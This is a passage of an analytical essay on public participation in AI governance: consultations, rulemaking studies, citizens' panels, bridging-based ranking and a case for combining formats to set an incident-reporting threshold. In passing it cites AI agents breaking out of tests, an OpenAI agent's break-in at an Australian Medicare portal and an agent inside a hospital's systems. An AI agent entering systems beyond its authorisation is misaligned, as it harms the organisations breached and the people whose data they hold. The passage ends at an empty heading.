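*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that about 95 percent of the 9,313 responses from individuals concerned copyright, and many of these were about the effect on artists. Over 90 percent of the individual responses were very short, negative and without substantive proposals. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the responses and found most of the policy ideas in 721 submissions from organisations.

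Nearly nine in ten responses were mainly about copyright. Copyright can't be the main AI concern of that many Americans, so the responses are not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls them. They do show that many artists object strongly to companies training AI on their work, and why. Open consultations are good for collecting objections and reasons like these.

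The study is more useful on how organisations disagreed. Technology companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation. The older sellers of business software tended to stress responsible use, while the frontier laboratories and internet platforms stressed speed. Anthropic was unusual among the companies in arguing for safety. Civil-society groups wanted the government to reduce harms and protect civil liberties, partly because they thought people wouldn't use AI they didn't trust. IFP similarly found that frontier developers tended to avoid discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

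The White House released the plan on 23 July. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 submissions from organisations and compared the plan with them.

| Common in the comments and taken up | Common in the comments but missing | Prominent in the plan but not in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Copyright | Opposition to "woke AI" |
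| Data centres and energy supply | A federal privacy law | Limiting funds for states with burdensome AI rules |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Guardrails for high-risk uses | A review of past consumer-protection cases against AI companies |

The first column doesn't show that the comments had any influence. Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI, and his administration would probably have favoured data centres even if nobody had written in. The second column is more informative, because nearly all the individuals who wrote in had raised copyright, which the plan omits. The White House may have had a good reason for this, such as leaving the matter to the courts. But artists who read the plan would have found no explanation, though Trump did discuss copyright in the speech that announced it.

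A British consultation on the same subject was more focused. The government's preferred option was to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that only 3 percent of respondents supported this, concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies. Opponents included writers, photographers and musicians, as well as people outside the creative industries who didn't want a company to use their family photos. Ministers later backed away from the option. The consultation was one of several pressures on them, along with a public campaign by musicians and repeated defeats in the House of Lords.

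Two other governments made it easier to trace the effect of comments. In March 2025 a working group advising California's governor published a draft on regulating advanced AI and received more than 60 submissions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises these and explains how the group used them. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, Canada published the results of its national consultation and recommendations from a task force of 26 experts before releasing its AI strategy. Canadians can therefore compare the strategy with this advice, which the government could no longer select or summarise to suit its plans.

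### Whose comments change rules

The best evidence on the influence of comments comes from American rulemaking. A federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule to see who got the changes they wanted. The White House had no duty to follow these steps when it wrote the Action Plan.

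Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that these commenters had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found no bias toward business.

Businesses get a second chance to influence a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but did not find the same for public-interest groups. A less open stage can therefore follow an open consultation, as it did with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

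Other groups sometimes succeed. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* presents research by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules after comments from interest groups, especially when a coalition represents varied kinds of people. Influence is hard to prove in all these studies, because a business may be more likely to comment when it expects to win, and an agency may already have been planning a change.

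An agency can also cite a comment without following it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-funded groups. Love attributes this to agencies expecting such groups to sue and wanting to show a court that they considered the groups' arguments.

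One theory of business influence is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else has. Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory on AI policy. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, removed duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. If companies were overwhelming officials with documented evidence, their comments should have cited more sources than other comments did.

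Among comments of equal length, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil-society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws and court cases about three times as often as the companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

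Self-citation was common in every group, and 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of it. Companies cited their own research less often than universities did, but 64 percent of the company research they cited had not been peer reviewed at the time, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues present this exploratory comparison only as a lead for further study.

These results are evidence against one route to capture, but companies may still have influence through lobbying officials, testifying in Congress and talking to the press. A company may also have unpublished facts, such as the cost of running a safety test, that it can include in a comment without citing anything. The study measured what commenters supplied but didn't examine what officials did with it.

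### Form letters and machine-written comments

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to send the same letter. Political scientists led by Steven Balla studied 1,049 such campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to the detailed comments that groups wrote themselves than to form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments better.

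Devin Judge-Lord objects in *Policy Influence* that this comparison treats two parts of one effort as rivals. At the Sierra Club, an environmental group, lawyers write long comments and a digital team organises form letters, but both want the same rule. He therefore looked at whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and found little evidence that public campaigns directly helped them. Campaigns did draw in members of Congress, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side did better. But those politicians disproportionately supported business-led coalitions, while public-interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

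Fake comments were a problem before AI chatbots. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. Officials could find many of the fakes because their wording was similar. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people he asked to identify them did no better than chance.

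Agencies aren't supposed to count comments as votes, but if a million fake ones arrive, staff still have to find the real arguments among them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Staff could count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating each one as separate evidence, and could flag near-identical machine-written comments from a single source. This would save a lot of reading, but software that groups similar letters may file a unique one, such as a lawyer's privacy objection, under "other". Staff should probably read the comments that fit no group before they read the summaries.

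Honest use of AI can also make a consultation less informative. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments written by people with comments drafted by language models. Among the human commenters, industry wrote mostly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal powers, unions about safety, and individuals about a range of concerns, but no group covered all of these. The models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry, and covered the proposal's provisions almost evenly, whereas people concentrated on a few. A nurse who asks a chatbot to improve her letter may therefore end up with one that resembles a trade association's and omits details about her ward that only she could have supplied.

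### Choosing a panel by lot

Fake and organised comments do little harm to a citizens' panel, because nobody can join by writing in. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or addresses, then draw the members by lot from those who accept. They stratify this second draw, which means setting quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education so that the panel matches the population.

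Without quotas, random selection can easily leave a minority out. If a group forms 5 percent of the population, each seat has a 95 percent chance of going to someone else. In a simple random panel of 40, the chance that the group gets no seats is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 percent. In a panel of 100, it is about 0.6 percent. A panel of 40 would contain two members of the group on average, but the chance that it contains one or none is about 40 percent, and a lone member may feel that she has to speak for the whole group. An organiser who stratifies can reserve two seats for the group, as long as two of its members accept.

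Quotas only work for characteristics the organiser measures. Suppose half the population worries about AI, and 6 percent of them accept an invitation but only 2 percent of the others do. Three quarters of the volunteers will then be worried, and a panel drawn from them could have the same imbalance even if it matched the country perfectly on age and region. Organisers can ask about attitudes to AI on the acceptance form and set quotas for the answers. They can also pay participants, which gives people with no interest in AI a reason to come.

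Even a perfectly drawn panel of 40 is too small to measure public opinion precisely. If 60 percent of the population would support a proposal after discussing it, the panel's vote could easily fall anywhere between 45 and 75 percent. Readers should therefore pay more attention to the panel's reasons than to its exact vote. Organisers need hundreds of people to measure opinion after discussion.

### Belgium, Meta and Anthropic

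While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, it convened a small panel of 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss the future of AI in the EU. Over three weekends between February and April, they heard from experts, deliberated in groups and produced nine main messages for policymakers. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, before the panel had finished, so the members could advise only on what should come next. It is hard to trace any European measure to their work.

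Meta used much larger groups in its forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in December 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality and had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. The second, in October 2023, was about AI chatbots and had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, questioned experts and then took the survey again. Most thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta could treat the results as a rough measurement of informed opinion, which the Belgian government could not do with 60 people. But Meta chose the subject, paid for the forum and decided what to do with the results, and outsiders can't easily tell which products it changed in response.

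Anthropic's 2023 experiment had a more measurable outcome. The company trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited the participants to resemble the adult population, but they weren't drawn by lot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They then trained one model on each constitution.

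The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the publicly written constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. This shows that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

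In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with the rules in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then listed which disagreements had led it to change the rules and which had not. Participants did not discuss the requests with each other, so the survey measured first reactions, but they could see what the company did with their responses. Also in 2025, Stanford's lab began an industry-wide forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. When several companies put the same questions to the same people, it is harder for any one company to choose questions that suit it.

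### Finding agreement online

Some organisers want to know what opposing groups could agree on, which consultations and polls are not designed to find. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues looked for such agreement by running online dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). They had first developed their method for an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI.

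In such a dialogue, a moderator asks an open question and everyone types an answer anonymously. Each participant then votes on some of the others' answers. Nobody has time to vote on all of them, so software predicts the missing votes from those already cast. The organisers then rank each answer by its support in the group that likes it least, which is a form of "bridging-based ranking".

Suppose 80 participants come from one side and 20 from the other.

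| | Support on the larger side | Support on the smaller side | Overall support | Lowest support on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 30% |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary vote would choose statement A, which most of the smaller side rejects. Ranking statements by their lowest support from either side chooses statement B, and gives both sides equal power without turning anyone away to even up the numbers. This method can discard a promising statement when the software wrongly predicts that one small subgroup will dislike it, so Konya and colleagues combined it with a second ranking adapted from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X.

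A language model then condensed the highest-ranked answers into a short list of statements, keeping the participants' words where possible. Native speakers checked the wording in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English, and reviewers from each side had to agree that the list was fair. Finally, all participants voted on the finished statements. The organisers used no predictions at this stage, so a software error could not produce a false finding of agreement.

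The process began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group said which acts it would not accept from the other side and which it would not commit itself. These lists matched better than participants might have feared. For example, Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as unacceptable, and Israeli participants had separately ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The Israeli group also listed justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as unacceptable. When a smaller group reviewed this, some members worried that it would prevent any discussion of why the attack had happened. The group agreed that participants could explain the causes of the attack but not claim that it was right.

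About 120 people joined the final dialogue. They agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent support on every side. They ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region. The least popular of these, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had at least 84 percent support on every side.

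Those figures are high partly because everyone involved was a peacebuilder who had chosen to take part. The organisers had no control group, and they published only selected results, so readers can't see where the participants disagreed. Konya works for the company whose software they used. He and his colleagues admit that the ranking favours bland statements, because it is easier to agree that leaders should recognise both sides' trauma than to agree on a border. The dialogue gave peace organisations a joint letter to use in their lobbying, but there is no evidence that any government changed its policy because of it.

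Participants in a similar dialogue between AI developers and their critics might well agree that AI should be safe but disagree about who should pay for safety tests. To keep broad agreement from hiding such disputes, organisers could ask participants to vote only on statements that specify who must do what, and publish the statements that did not pass.

### Competence, framing and neglect

How well a citizens' panel can judge AI policy depends on what the organisers ask. Sceptics doubt that people without training can do it after a few weekends, and a panel would be a poor judge of whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. It is better suited to deciding whether a chatbot may pretend to be human, since the answer partly depends on what people are comfortable with.

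There is also good evidence that people in these meetings do more than repeat their first reactions. In 2019 researchers from Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend on immigration, health care and other disputed subjects, and surveyed a control group that stayed at home. The participants changed their views considerably, and supporters of the two parties moved closer together. However, a change of mind isn't always an improvement, since a slanted briefing would change minds too.

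The organiser's choices therefore matter a great deal. Davies, in *Participatory Governance of AI*, reports a challenge raised at a 2025 international meeting on open government about whether participation is genuine if the organisers have already assumed that AI is the solution. A health ministry that asks a panel how hospitals should use AI to prioritise patients has already made the most important decision, that hospitals should use it. Consultations are less vulnerable to this because respondents can reject the question. Thousands of artists did so when the White House asked for ideas to promote American AI, replying that companies were taking their work. Panel members depend more on the agenda and speakers the organisers choose. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting critics help write the questions and letting members call their own witnesses. Konya and colleagues had representatives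 of each side review every question before participants saw it.

The most serious objection is that decision-makers ignore the results. Tina Park of Partnership on AI warns of this in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI* (2025). Participants may feel that they have wasted their time, and a company can use the exercise to make a harmful product look socially responsible. AI panels are too recent to provide much evidence on whether decision-makers act on their recommendations, but panels on other subjects do. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drawn by lot wrote 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", and he accepted all but three. His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the citizens gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

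Ireland did better with a panel on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 members recommended legalisation, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The Irish parliament had agreed in advance how it would consider the result, whereas the French citizens relied on the president's promise. A proposed Citizens' Track at the UN would also need to settle who must respond to its recommendations, with nearly 200 governments involved.

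Organisers can also make people feel heard without giving them more influence. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested an AI tool that finds and summarises what residents have said at council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. After using it, 46 percent of the 72 participants agreed that their own voice was heard in local government, up from 28 percent. Their belief that speakers influence the council barely changed, which was reasonable because the tool had not changed how the councils made decisions.

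## The argument for running several formats at once

A citizens' panel may miss a legal flaw, and a private meeting gives the public no say, so it seems sensible to run both and add experts for the technical questions. The argument for combining formats in this way has four premises:

1. Decisions about AI have to serve several aims, such as candour, accuracy and legitimacy.
2. The features that help a format serve one aim make it worse at serving another.
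3. Results from one format can correct or complete the results of another.
4. An additional format contributes more than it costs.

If all four hold for a decision, whoever is making it should use more than one format. They hold for only some decisions, so it helps to test them on a case.

### An example: when to report an incident

A government that wants to make AI developers report incidents has to set a threshold for reporting. If the threshold is too low, developers will report every odd output and officials will stop reading the reports. If it is too high, the government will hear about a dangerous pattern only after it has hurt somebody. The government has to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and how soon the report is due. A rule that covered only injuries and financial losses might have missed the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

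The volume of reports is a practical difficulty. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an OECD monitor that recorded about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase presumably reflects wider use of AI and more press coverage. Even so, an office with enough staff to investigate 400 incidents a year could not cope with 7,900.

Each format would contribute something different to the threshold.

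| Question | Closed-door discussion | Public process | Expert dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | How often agents break out of tests without doing harm | Harms that developers overlook, such as a wrongly cancelled benefit | Which near misses tend to come before serious accidents |
| How serious? | What companies would do to avoid having to report | Which harms people most want the government to know about | How to measure severity the same way at every company |
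| How soon? | How long an internal investigation really takes | How long the people affected are willing to wait | How fast the damage can spread |

In a closed-door discussion, an engineer might admit that a broad reporting rule would tempt her managers to stop looking for incidents, since a company can't report incidents it hasn't found. She is unlikely to write that in a public comment. A welfare charity could use the public process to describe errors that never appear in a developer's logs because they happen at the customer's end. Experts could work out whether the engineer's near misses and the charity's errors should be rated on the same scale.

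### Different aims, and how far they conflict

The best-known theoretical support for combining formats is *Deliberative Systems*, a book edited by Parkinson and Mansbridge (2012). In its opening chapter, eight theorists, including Jane Mansbridge and Archon Fung, criticise earlier research for looking for the best possible single forum. They argue that no forum, however well designed, could make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate. They therefore study parliaments, agencies, experts, campaigners and media as a system whose parts divide the work and affect one another, and they would judge both the whole system and each part. Dean et al. (2019) say this approach now predominates in research on deliberative democracy.

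According to the chapter, a deliberative system should produce well-informed decisions, promote mutual respect among citizens, and include people on equal terms. These functions can conflict. For instance, a rowdy protest may force officials to notice a group they had ignored while making everybody less civil. A system can also benefit from a part that looks bad on its own. Heckling among British MPs is poor deliberation, for example, but it gives them a reason to find flaws in a government's argument.

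The incident threshold clearly involves several aims: accurate information about failures, terms that developers will follow, and public acceptance of what the government will and won't hear about. But many AI policy decisions are simpler. The choice of file format for incident reports, for example, has to serve technical accuracy and little else. The premise that there are several aims therefore has to be checked for each decision.

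The claim that the aims conflict is right about candour and accountability, but other conflicts are milder than they look. A citizens' panel that questions specialists serves public values and accuracy at once, and Naurin found that lobbyists use public-spirited arguments even in private. One body can also hold a closed session on unrepaired flaws and then publish its decision with reasons. When aims conflict, different parts of the discussion need different conditions. A separate format is one way to provide them, though it is sometimes expensive.

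### Whether one format corrects another

Parkinson and Mansbridge's book gives an example of the mistakes that experts make on their own. In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to decide whether to expand its main site or build a second branch elsewhere. It consulted specialists on matters from parking to the cost of medical equipment, and they favoured the branch, which would be closer to people with little access to care. Spokespeople for black Chicagoans then objected. The public hospital was racially integrated, and they feared that a branch in the chosen area would undermine a proposed campaign to make the private hospitals there integrate too. The experts had never considered this, and consulting more specialists in the same subjects would not have helped, because the missing fact was about a political campaign.

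A new format can also displace an old one. When the British government introduced citizens' juries into health policy, the juries deliberated well but weakened and partly displaced existing advocacy groups. They also gave the wider debate a focal point, so the overall effect was mixed. A ministry that convenes a panel on AI incidents may likewise feel that it has heard from the public and stop consulting the welfare charity, which knows about more cases than 50 randomly chosen people.

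The eight theorists describe two opposite ways the connections between parts can fail. If the parts are decoupled, good reasons from one never reach the others, and if they are coupled too tightly, they all make the same mistake. Their example of the second failure is the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when no American institution gave the argument against it a hearing. A milder version could occur in AI policy if the same 30 people attend the private meeting, write the public comments and advise the expert panel, because the three formats would then work much like one.

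Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, urge caution about the merits of the systems approach and doubt that it still expresses deliberative democracy as an ideal. A practical version of their worry is that judging all the formats together makes it easy to excuse a weak one. A ministry could defend a consultation that nobody read by saying that the expert panel was excellent. The eight theorists themselves warn that without clear criteria an analyst can find a useful function for anything. A sensible precaution is to give each format a task beforehand at which failure would be visible. If the consultation on the threshold is supposed to find harms that developers overlook and it finds none, it has failed, however good the rest of the process was.

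### A private deal still needs consent

Political scientists who study diplomacy give a different reason for connecting private talks with a wider audience. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators first strike a tentative deal (Level I), then each side's constituents decide whether to accept it (Level II). The constituents can't amend the deal without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the deals a side's constituents would accept its "win-set", and an agreement is possible only if the win-sets overlap. The model also fits domestic negotiations, such as those between management and a trade union.

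Suppose the ministry and the AI developers meet privately to decide how large a financial loss must be before a developer has to report it. The companies' boards would accept any figure of $1 million or more. Parliament would accept any figure up to $5 million. The negotiators settle on $4 million. A serious accident then shifts opinion, and parliament rejects anything above $2 million. The ministry has to break a promise it made in good faith, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. If the negotiators had known where opinion was heading, they could have agreed on a figure between $1 million and $2 million.

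A narrow win-set can also strengthen a negotiator. Once parliament's limit is $2 million, the ministry can truthfully tell the companies that it could never get $4 million approved. American officials used this tactic when they warned Panama that a canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if parliament insisted on a figure below $1 million, the win-sets would no longer overlap and there would be no deal.

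People can give or withhold consent without a formal vote. In Putnam's example, the government of an indebted country agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but the country's unions refuse to cooperate. A reporting rule also depends on cooperation, because engineers who find it pointless can record less.

Publicity can destroy a deal as well as test it. The American and Iranian governments seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public. This could be an argument for keeping the public out until the end, though a deal that survives only in secret fails Kant's publicity test, and many Americans were glad that this one collapsed.

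Two sets of talks can also achieve something that neither would achieve alone. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and the United States promised to remove price controls on domestic oil. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used that pressure to win the argument at home. American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. A company's safety team that wants stricter reporting could use the recommendations of a citizens' panel in the same way.

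This is weaker support for public processes than it may seem. Putnam was explaining how negotiations work, and his Level II can consist of agencies, interest groups or (in Japan in 1930) the armed forces. Leaders can also avoid Level II. *The Ratification Premium*, an article about hawkish and dovish presidents, cites research on how democratic leaders escape domestic constraints by making deals with other elites or shaping policies so that voters find it harder to hold them to account. A ministry that puts its threshold in an obscure technical annex may never need anyone's consent. The two-level game therefore gives officials a selfish reason to consult only people who can block the deal.

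### How much more do three formats find?

How much extra formats improve accuracy depends on how often they miss the same problems. Suppose the draft rule has a flaw, such as letting developers ignore a break-in if the agent stole nothing. As invented figures, say a closed-door discussion has a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw, a public process 0.3 and an expert dialogue 0.4.

If the formats miss the flaw independently of one another, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.21, so together they find it 79 percent of the time. But if the public process and the expert dialogue find only flaws that the closed-door discussion would also have found, the three together find it 50 percent of the time, the same as the closed-door discussion alone.

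Real formats probably fall in between, because some flaws are hard for everybody to see. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and the three formats find them with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The other half are hard, perhaps because only one company has the relevant data, and each format finds those with a chance of 0.1. Averaged over all flaws, the formats are as good as before. Together they find 98.5 percent of the easy flaws but only 27 percent of the hard ones, or about 63 percent overall.

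| How the formats' blind spots relate | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| The weaker formats find nothing new | 50% |
| Some flaws are hard for every format | 63% |
| The formats are independent | 79% |
| Each format finds what the others miss | Up to 100% |

The last row is possible because the three chances add up to more than 1. An organiser who wants to find flaws should therefore look for formats with different blind spots, even if some are weak on their own. Formats with different names can still share blind spots. Parkinson and Mansbridge's contributors use the term "social domination" for a system in which one interest or class has undue influence over many of its parts, and wealth is their main example. Large AI developers can afford to attend the private meeting, write the longest comment and fund the research that the experts read. If they do all three, all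 three formats may have the same blind spot.

Finding a flaw is also useless if nobody tells the people who write the rule. As Owen and Smith summarise it, the political theorist John Dryzek's scheme for a deliberative system includes both passing the public's views to decision-makers and holding decision-makers accountable to the public. Suppose that only half of what each format finds reaches the drafters. The chances that each format alerts them to the flaw fall to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2, and even if the formats are independent, the drafters hear about it only 49 percent of the time. A single closed-door discussion whose findings always reached them would do slightly better. A ministry with a small budget might therefore get more from a clerk who tracks every finding than from a third format.

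The same numbers can show whether an extra format is worth its cost. If the formats are independent and nothing is lost on the way, the closed-door discussion and the expert dialogue together find the flaw 70 percent of the time, and adding the public process raises that by nine percentage points. If an undetected flaw would cost society $10 million, those nine points are worth $900,000. An open consultation that costs $200,000 would be worth holding, but a citizens' panel that costs $1.5 million would not, unless the government also wanted it for another reason, usually legitimacy.

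### Why legitimacy doesn't add up

Legitimacy can't be calculated this way, because people judge whether a decision was fair by the whole process, and one bad stage can undermine the good ones. A flaw found by one format, by contrast, stays found even if the other two miss it. Suppose the ministry convenes a fair citizens' panel, gets careful advice from experts, and then lets the developers rewrite the threshold in private. Few panel members would consider the result mostly legitimate because two of the three stages were sound, and they might well be angrier than if the ministry had never asked them.

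People also judge the same feature of a process differently. A private meeting that persuades developers that the government listened to them may also persuade everyone else that the developers wrote the rule. Another such meeting would increase the threshold's legitimacy among developers but reduce it among everyone else.

Holding more meetings doesn't help people who can't get into any of them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a UN count of seven recent international AI governance initiatives. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. An eighth initiative with the same participants would not have made the results any more legitimate in those 118 countries.

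People also have to know that a process took place. British Columbia and Ontario each convened a citizens' assembly to design a new voting system and then put its proposal to a referendum. The proposal won 58 percent of the vote in British Columbia and 37 percent in Ontario. Newspapers in British Columbia were generally more favourable to the idea of an assembly and spent more time explaining how theirs worked. This may have contributed to the gap, but the two assemblies also proposed different voting systems. The British Columbia assembly had no budget for publicising its recommendation, and Parkinson and Mansbridge's contributors think the government was wrong to rely on the press to connect the assembly with the public.

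### Objections

Critics of multi-track engagement often suspect that the public track exists to provide cover. The ministry may have agreed the threshold with the developers before opening the consultation, so that thousands of people comment on a settled question. This is the most serious objection, because officials who want cover will choose the most impressive public process they can fund. Outsiders can check for this by asking the ministry, before the consultation begins, which parts of the threshold are still open and what would change its mind. They can also ask for a dated draft before and after each private meeting. If the threshold rises from $1 million to $4 million between drafts, the ministry will have to explain why, even if it doesn't say who asked for the change.

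Running several formats also gives people more chances to get their way. A developer that fails to persuade the experts to drop a 24-hour deadline can raise it again in the private meeting as a practical difficulty. Haeder and Yackee's findings on late lobbying over American rules suggest that this risk is real. But some second attempts deserve to succeed. The campaigners in Chicago, for example, had a relevant fact that the experts lacked. A reasonable rule would let anyone bring a new argument to a later stage, but require the organisers to send it back, anonymously if necessary, to the group that dealt with the question before.

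Inviting organisations to take part in every format burdens small ones most. If a good reply to the consultation takes 40 hours, an expert workshop takes 30 including preparation, and a private meeting takes 10, one person needs two weeks to do all three. A developer with 20 policy staff would hardly notice, but a charity with three employees may have to neglect the people it helps. More formats can therefore make a process less inclusive, contrary to the organisers' intention. Organisers could pay small groups for their time, let one written submission serve all the formats, or drop a format.

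The formats may produce contradictory results. The citizens' panel might want reports within 24 hours, the experts within three days and the companies within 15. Some contradictions can be resolved because the groups are answering different questions. Here the panel is talking about when people want a warning, and the companies about when they will know the cause, so a government could ask for a short notice within a day and a full report within two weeks. Other conflicts can't be resolved this way. If the panel wants every report published and the companies say that publication would make them record less, a minister has to choose, and she can pick the result that supports what she already wanted. That will be harder if the ministry has said in advance which format has most weight on which question.

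Delay is a problem when harm continues in the meantime. If each format takes four months, running them one after another takes a year. Running them at once takes four months, but then the experts can't examine what the panel proposes, and the consultation may concern a draft that the private meeting has already changed. Owen and Smith report that the theorist Robert Goodin thinks different forums can supply different virtues as long as they come in the right order or combination. John Parkinson similarly stresses timing as a policy moves from definition through discussion and decision to implementation. These views pose a problem for the argument, because its four premises support using several formats but don't show that they should run at the same time. One compromise is to start them together, exchange interim results after two months, and let each group respond to the others. The government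 could also impose a provisional threshold on the first day and revise it later, so that developers have to report something during the discussions.

### Matching the format to the severity of the risk

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead propose choosing formats by the severity of the risk. The UN's scientific panel would help sort AI risks into classes. Technical experts would discuss routine risks in regular exchanges, and specialised international and regional bodies would join in when a risk concerned a particular sector. National representatives, and if necessary senior government leaders, would take up highly sensitive risks and those that could affect whole systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the scale on which countries rate nuclear events from 1 to 7 as a model for an agreed classification.

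Nobody could convene a citizens' panel, a private meeting and an expert workshop for each of 7,900 incidents. This severity rule saves ministers' time for the dangers that need it and spares small organisations many meetings. Because the proposal would work through the UN, where every member state has a seat, it might also reach the 118 countries that the earlier initiatives left out.

Its main weakness is that an organiser can't tell from severity what people disagree about. An AI system that ranks applicants for social housing may pose only a routine risk by global standards, yet the dispute over it is mostly about fairness, which technical experts can't settle. A flaw that could let an agent shut down a power grid is extremely severe, but everybody wants it fixed and the remaining questions are technical. Senior leaders would need to know about the flaw but could contribute little to the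 repair.

A severity rule also requires someone to judge how serious a risk is before much is known about it. OpenAI's staff treated the Medicare breach as a purely technical matter. Under the rule, that judgement would have kept the breach among the experts until someone disagreed. The rule helps even less in setting the incident threshold, because setting the threshold means deciding which risks are serious.

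None of the three levels in the proposal includes the public. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want citizens to give feedback and monitor policy, and they warn that rule-making by a single kind of actor would undermine legitimacy and public trust. But they don't say how citizens' feedback would enter the dialogue about any particular risk. The two approaches work better as successive steps. A government could use several formats to set a severity threshold, then use that threshold to decide who deals with each report. Experts would handle most reports, and a minister would see the few that passed the threshold.

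### When a single format is better

In an emergency, a private call is usually enough. A developer that discovers its agent inside a hospital's computer system should call the hospital and the responsible agency. Other people can discuss the incident once the agent is out.

A single format is also better when only one aim is at stake. Engineers can choose the file format for incident reports without help from a citizens' panel. If all the possible deadlines for disclosing a breach are workable and the only question is how soon the people affected should hear about it, a citizens' panel can answer that without a private negotiation. Low stakes also favor a single format, because a small change to a reporting form doesn't justify three sets of meetings, even if each would have found something.

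Sometimes none of the three formats is the right way to decide. *Involve's Deliberative systems thinking*, from a British charity that promotes public participation, raises the question of when deliberation is appropriate and when another method would be more democratic. If the arguments about the threshold are already well known and people disagree only about how much burden to put on developers, an open vote in parliament may be fairer than another round of engagement, because voters can remove the members who cast it.

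Finally, a government shouldn't open a public process that it has no power or intention to respond to. If it has already promised other countries a threshold of $2 million, it should publish the figure and explain it, which the OECD would call "information". People could then spend their time on the parts of the rule that are still open, such as the deadline.

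## Processes that combined the formats

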